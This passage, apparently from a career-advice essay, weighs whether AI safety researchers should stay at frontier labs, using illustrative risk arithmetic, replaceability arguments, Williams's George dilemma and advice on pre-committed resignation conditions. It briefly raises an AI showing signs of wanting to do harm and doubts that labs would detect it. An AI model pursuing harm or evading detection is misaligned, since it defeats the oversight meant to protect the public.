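| Extra harm from lent credibility | *K* | 8 | 1 |
| Value of staying | | 35 | 14 |
| Outside work | *W* | 15 | 22 |
| Speaking out | *V* | 5 | 3 |
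| Value of leaving | | 20 | 25 |

Ruth's company has hardly any safeguards, so each new one could remove a lot of risk, but managers ignore most of what her team proposes. If she left, they would probably not replace her. Multiplying her first three figures gives 48, and subtracting 13 for the two harms leaves 35. That is more than the 20 she would achieve by leaving, so she should stay.

Owen's company uses most of what he builds. But its second choice for his job would have done 85 percent of the same good. His work there is worth 18, less 4 for the harms, for a net 14, and he would do more good by leaving.

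Changing one estimate would reverse either answer. If Ruth's chance of adoption fell from 30 to 20 percent, staying would be worth 19 and she should go. That drop could happen if the company moved its most advanced project into a closed group. If the share of Owen's work that a replacement would not do rose from 15 to 25 percent, staying would be worth 26 and he should stay. The share might be that high if he were the only person who understood an important part of the monitoring system.

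As a check on scale, 1,000 people who each reduced the risk by as much as Ruth does would together lower it by 3.5 percentage points, if their effects simply added up. Someone who credits their own job with a full percentage point is claiming nearly 300 times Ruth's effect.

*C* is probably the hardest term to estimate. If each extra year of preparation lowered the risk by one percentage point, each extra day would lower it by about 27 per million. Ruth's assumed *C* of 5 therefore means that her work brings dangerous AI forward by four to five hours. If her work brought it forward by a whole day, staying would be worth only 13 and she should leave. Nobody can tell whether a monitoring system speeds up a company by five hours or by a day. This uncertainty favours safety work that does little to improve the product.

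*V* depends on timing. Ruth can resign only once, and a warning might carry more weight after the company had ignored a serious incident. But by then she might have lost access to the evidence, or the public might have grown used to such warnings.

### How replaceable a safety researcher is

Owen's answer depends mostly on *u*, and some people think that *u* is close to zero in any competitive job. They conclude that they can ignore the harm done by a harmful job, or that there is little point in taking a useful one. 80,000 Hours rejected both conclusions in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) and apologised for having sometimes presented the idea too simply. It worried that it had put people off valuable jobs. The argument shows that a worker's true effect is smaller than the visible one, but even half of a great deal of harm is still a great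 deal. The argument alone doesn't show how much smaller the effect is, because that depends on whether the employer could hire anyone else, how good the runner-up is, and what the runner-up would do instead.

The runner-up's other options can reverse Owen's answer. Suppose the runner-up, if not hired by the lab, would join an outside evaluator in a post that nobody else would fill, and remove 20 per million there. Owen frees the runner-up to do that by staying, so staying is worth 34 and leaving is still worth 25. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes the same effect in fields short of skilled people, where taking one job frees another applicant to fill a job that would have stayed empty. Both posts are then filled whatever Owen does, so he only has to ask which person suits which post.

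If the runner-up would otherwise write advertising software, Owen doesn't free anyone for safety work by staying. If he leaves, the runner-up joins the field, and the original comparison of 14 with 25 still holds.

The chain can be long, since whoever fills a vacancy usually leaves another. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the Iteration Effect and criticises analysis that stops at the first replacement. Nobody can trace the whole chain, but knowing the first step or two may be enough to decide. 80,000 Hours suggests asking an employer what it would do if it could not hire you. Owen could also find out how long the last vacancy on his team stayed open and where the unsuccessful finalists went.

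A safety researcher who leaves may also be replaced by someone less careful. A mediocre surgeon still saves most patients, but a safety evaluator who trusts the company too readily can be worse than none, because the launch then goes ahead with an expert's approval. In that case *u* is above 100 percent. At 110 percent, staying would be worth 128 to Owen, about five times as much as leaving.

This argument is powerful but also very convenient, because almost anyone can imagine a worse successor. It needs evidence about who actually gets such jobs. One case at OpenAI is mildly reassuring. Saachi Jain had only recently taken over from Johannes Heidecke when she defended the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. This proves little, but it is a reason not to assume that the next person will approve everything.

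The argument is much weaker for capabilities jobs. Someone who takes one to slow the work down has to persuade the lab that they are the best candidate and then achieve less than the runner-up would have.

### George the chemist

Even a correct calculation of the consequences might not settle what someone ought to do. The philosopher Bernard Williams made the best-known case for this in *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), with the story of George. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would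 pursue the research more zealously. He admits this is partly why he wants George to take the job.

Utilitarians, who think the right act is whichever produces the most well-being, would tell George to take the job and think the answer obvious. Williams thought this answer was wrong. On the utilitarian view, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, an idea Williams called negative responsibility. George may have built his life around opposing these weapons. A utilitarian counts this commitment as one source of satisfaction among many, and expects George to set it aside because another chemist is keen to do the work. Williams considered this an attack on George's integrity in the literal sense, because George's actions would no longer come from his own convictions.

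George cannot answer Williams's objection by including his own distress in the calculation. Williams pointed out that if taking the job is the better choice before George's feelings are counted, a strict utilitarian has to treat those feelings as irrational and give them little or no weight. For the same reason, Ruth could not answer Williams by subtracting a few points for guilt.

Williams thought other considerations could outweigh personal conviction. In his other example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting the twentieth himself. Williams thought Jim probably should, but that it was not obvious.

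MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the consequentialist reply, which judges the job by its results. He argues that taking a harmful job need not leave anyone worse off if the person does no more harm in it than whoever would otherwise have taken it. He imagines an engineer who joins an oil company, causes no more pollution than the next candidate would have, and gives much of her salary to charity. The people at risk from climate change, he argues, would all want her to take the job if they understood the situation.

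MacAskill's historical examples are harder to dismiss. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them badly, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Friedrich Engels worked a job he hated at a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by doing this than he would have by refusing, because he put his cause before his own distaste.

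MacAskill accepts Williams's verdict on George for the sake of argument. But he thinks many people have no deep commitment against the industry they are considering. Others object to it only because they assume that working there must do harm, and if they are wrong, integrity requires them to change their minds.

A researcher therefore has to know what they are committed to. If Ruth cares most about preventing a catastrophe, a job that makes one less likely fits her convictions, but if she has resolved never to help a company build superintelligence, staying would damage her integrity in the way Williams described, however much it reduced the risk. Her position is easier than George's in one way, because her own work reduces the danger, while he could at best do harmful work with less enthusiasm than another chemist would. Someone who builds more powerful models in the hope of slowing their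 development is closer to George's position.

MacAskill later co-wrote 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which is much more cautious. It advises against nearly all jobs that directly do serious harm, even when the benefits seem larger. Such jobs can damage a person's character and reputation in ways that a calculation of harms and benefits leaves out, and people who calculate very large benefits have usually overestimated them. Moral theory is also uncertain. In a survey of 931 professional philosophers, fewer than a quarter accepted or leaned towards consequentialism.

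The guide tentatively suggests that many people would accept a serious harm if the benefits were about 100 times larger, though strict consequentialists might accept benefits only 10 times larger and others might want more than 1,000 times. If the harm is only a side effect, two to five times may be enough.

Ruth's benefit of 48 is less than four times her harm of 13, and Owen's benefit of 18 is four and a half times his harm of 4. Both ratios are far below 100, so Ruth and Owen have to rely on the lower threshold. That seems fair for people who build monitoring systems, since any help they give to the product is a side effect. But under the guide, it also matters whether the people who bear the harm have consented. The public has never agreed to the risk from frontier AI, so on a strict reading both should probably leave.

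One answer is that the people who bear the extra risk also benefit from the larger reduction in risk, so neither Ruth nor Owen is sacrificing one group for another. This is persuasive if their estimates are right, but if they have overestimated the benefits, they have exposed everyone to more danger without asking.

When he explained his move to Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith raised the further difficulty that a job at a harmful institution can have good consequences and still be wrong. One way to test this is to ask what everyone who reasons the same way ought to do. The credibility Owen lends the company adds only 1 per million to the harm, but the company can call itself careful because it has 300 people like him. If they all left at once, it would lose much of its reputation for care and most of its safeguards. Carlsmith did not try to settle the calculation and relied instead on his intuition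 about people he knew.

### Choosing the role before the company

Ruth and Owen build similar systems, so their answers differ because of their employers. Across all the jobs at a lab, the type of work often matters more than the employer. 80,000 Hours thinks some jobs reduce the risk even at a company that is making the world more dangerous overall. It guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is useful however responsible the company is, but that working in communications is useful only if the company itself is good for the world.

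A researcher should therefore decide what work they would do each day, and check whether it would help at a mediocre company, before comparing employers. Someone who chooses the company first may accept whatever job it offers. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try out for other roles during the hiring process. Jobs also change after people start, so a researcher should repeat the assessment for each new role.

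### Writing down what would make you leave

Anyone who waits until a crisis to decide what would justify resigning will make that decision among colleagues they like, often with shares at stake. Writing the conditions down beforehand helps, but some conditions work much better than others.

In 80,000 Hours' July 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Robert Wiblin asked Karnofsky how capable AI would have to become before Anthropic should stop. Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said capability alone would not decide it. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would no longer want to be part of the work. If the evidence was unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve. It might persuade governments and other labs to act, or they might laugh and carry on. He did not think he could draw a line in advance.

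Karnofsky's first condition is clear, but it would apply very late, and only if the lab noticed the signs. METR's review gives some reason to doubt that it would. Most real decisions will probably be unclear cases, which he leaves entirely to his judgement at the time. An executive deciding for a whole company may need that freedom, but an employee deciding only about one job can set firmer conditions.

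Carlsmith set himself a more practical condition. If working at Anthropic stopped him from doing roughly the amount and kind of public writing he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave. He also said he hoped to admit it and go if he came to think the job was a mistake, though he expected that if he left, it would most likely be for better work elsewhere. The condition about writing is the most useful because he can check it without confidential information, and his readers can partly check it too. The others depend on his opinion at the time, which the job may have changed.

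Researchers can base such conditions on the sums. Ruth's answer reverses when the chance that her team's proposals are adopted falls to about one in five. In January she could write that she will leave by March if fewer than one in five of those proposals are in use by 1 December. If Owen stays because only he understands the monitoring system, he could plan to leave once two colleagues can run it without him.

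Other conditions can cover single events. A researcher might decide to resign if the company asks them to sign a safety report they believe is misleading, or if it moves them to product work for more than three months. For each condition, the researcher should specify something they can observe and a date by which they will act.

### Telling someone and setting dates

Conditions for leaving are easy to forget if they are kept private. The main advice from 80,000 Hours is to stay in close contact with outsiders who worry about the same risks, and to have friends whose income does not depend on the company's success. MacAskill suggests that people who take lucrative jobs in order to donate announce their plan widely, so that abandoning it would be embarrassing.

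Lab staff have to be more discreet, but they can still give a friend a copy of their conditions for leaving. On an agreed date, the friend asks whether any of the conditions has been met. Staff should word the conditions so that a yes or no answer reveals nothing confidential.

Two reviews a year are probably enough, with an extra one after any serious incident. It makes sense to avoid launches, when everyone is tired, and share vesting dates. Fixed dates also make the job easier to live with. 80,000 Hours lists the stress of repeatedly asking whether one's work does harm as a drawback of these jobs. Someone who knows the next review is in June can get on with the work until then.

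The arrangement can still fail. The warning signs include:

- The conditions keep moving. A safeguard that the company had to install by December now has until the summer.
- A condition comes true, and the researcher finds a reason why this time does not count.
- The researcher cannot name a decision from the past year that would have been different without them.
- Their work has drifted towards the product in steps that each seemed too small to mention.
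- Their main reason for staying is a future crisis in which the company will need them, but they have no evidence that executives would consult them.
- They have stopped talking to the friend who has the list, or the friend has joined the company.

Changing a condition is sometimes right. If Ruth learns that one of her proposals matters more than all the others together, counting proposals no longer makes sense. She should make the change before she knows the result, and explain it to her friend at the time. If she makes it after the deadline and it gives the company another year, she should assume she is making excuses.

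People can also make the opposite mistake and set conditions that no company could meet. A researcher who would resign over any delay to any safeguard will have a reason to leave within weeks. They have in effect already decided to go, and would do better to plan a good departure than to wait for the company to break a condition.
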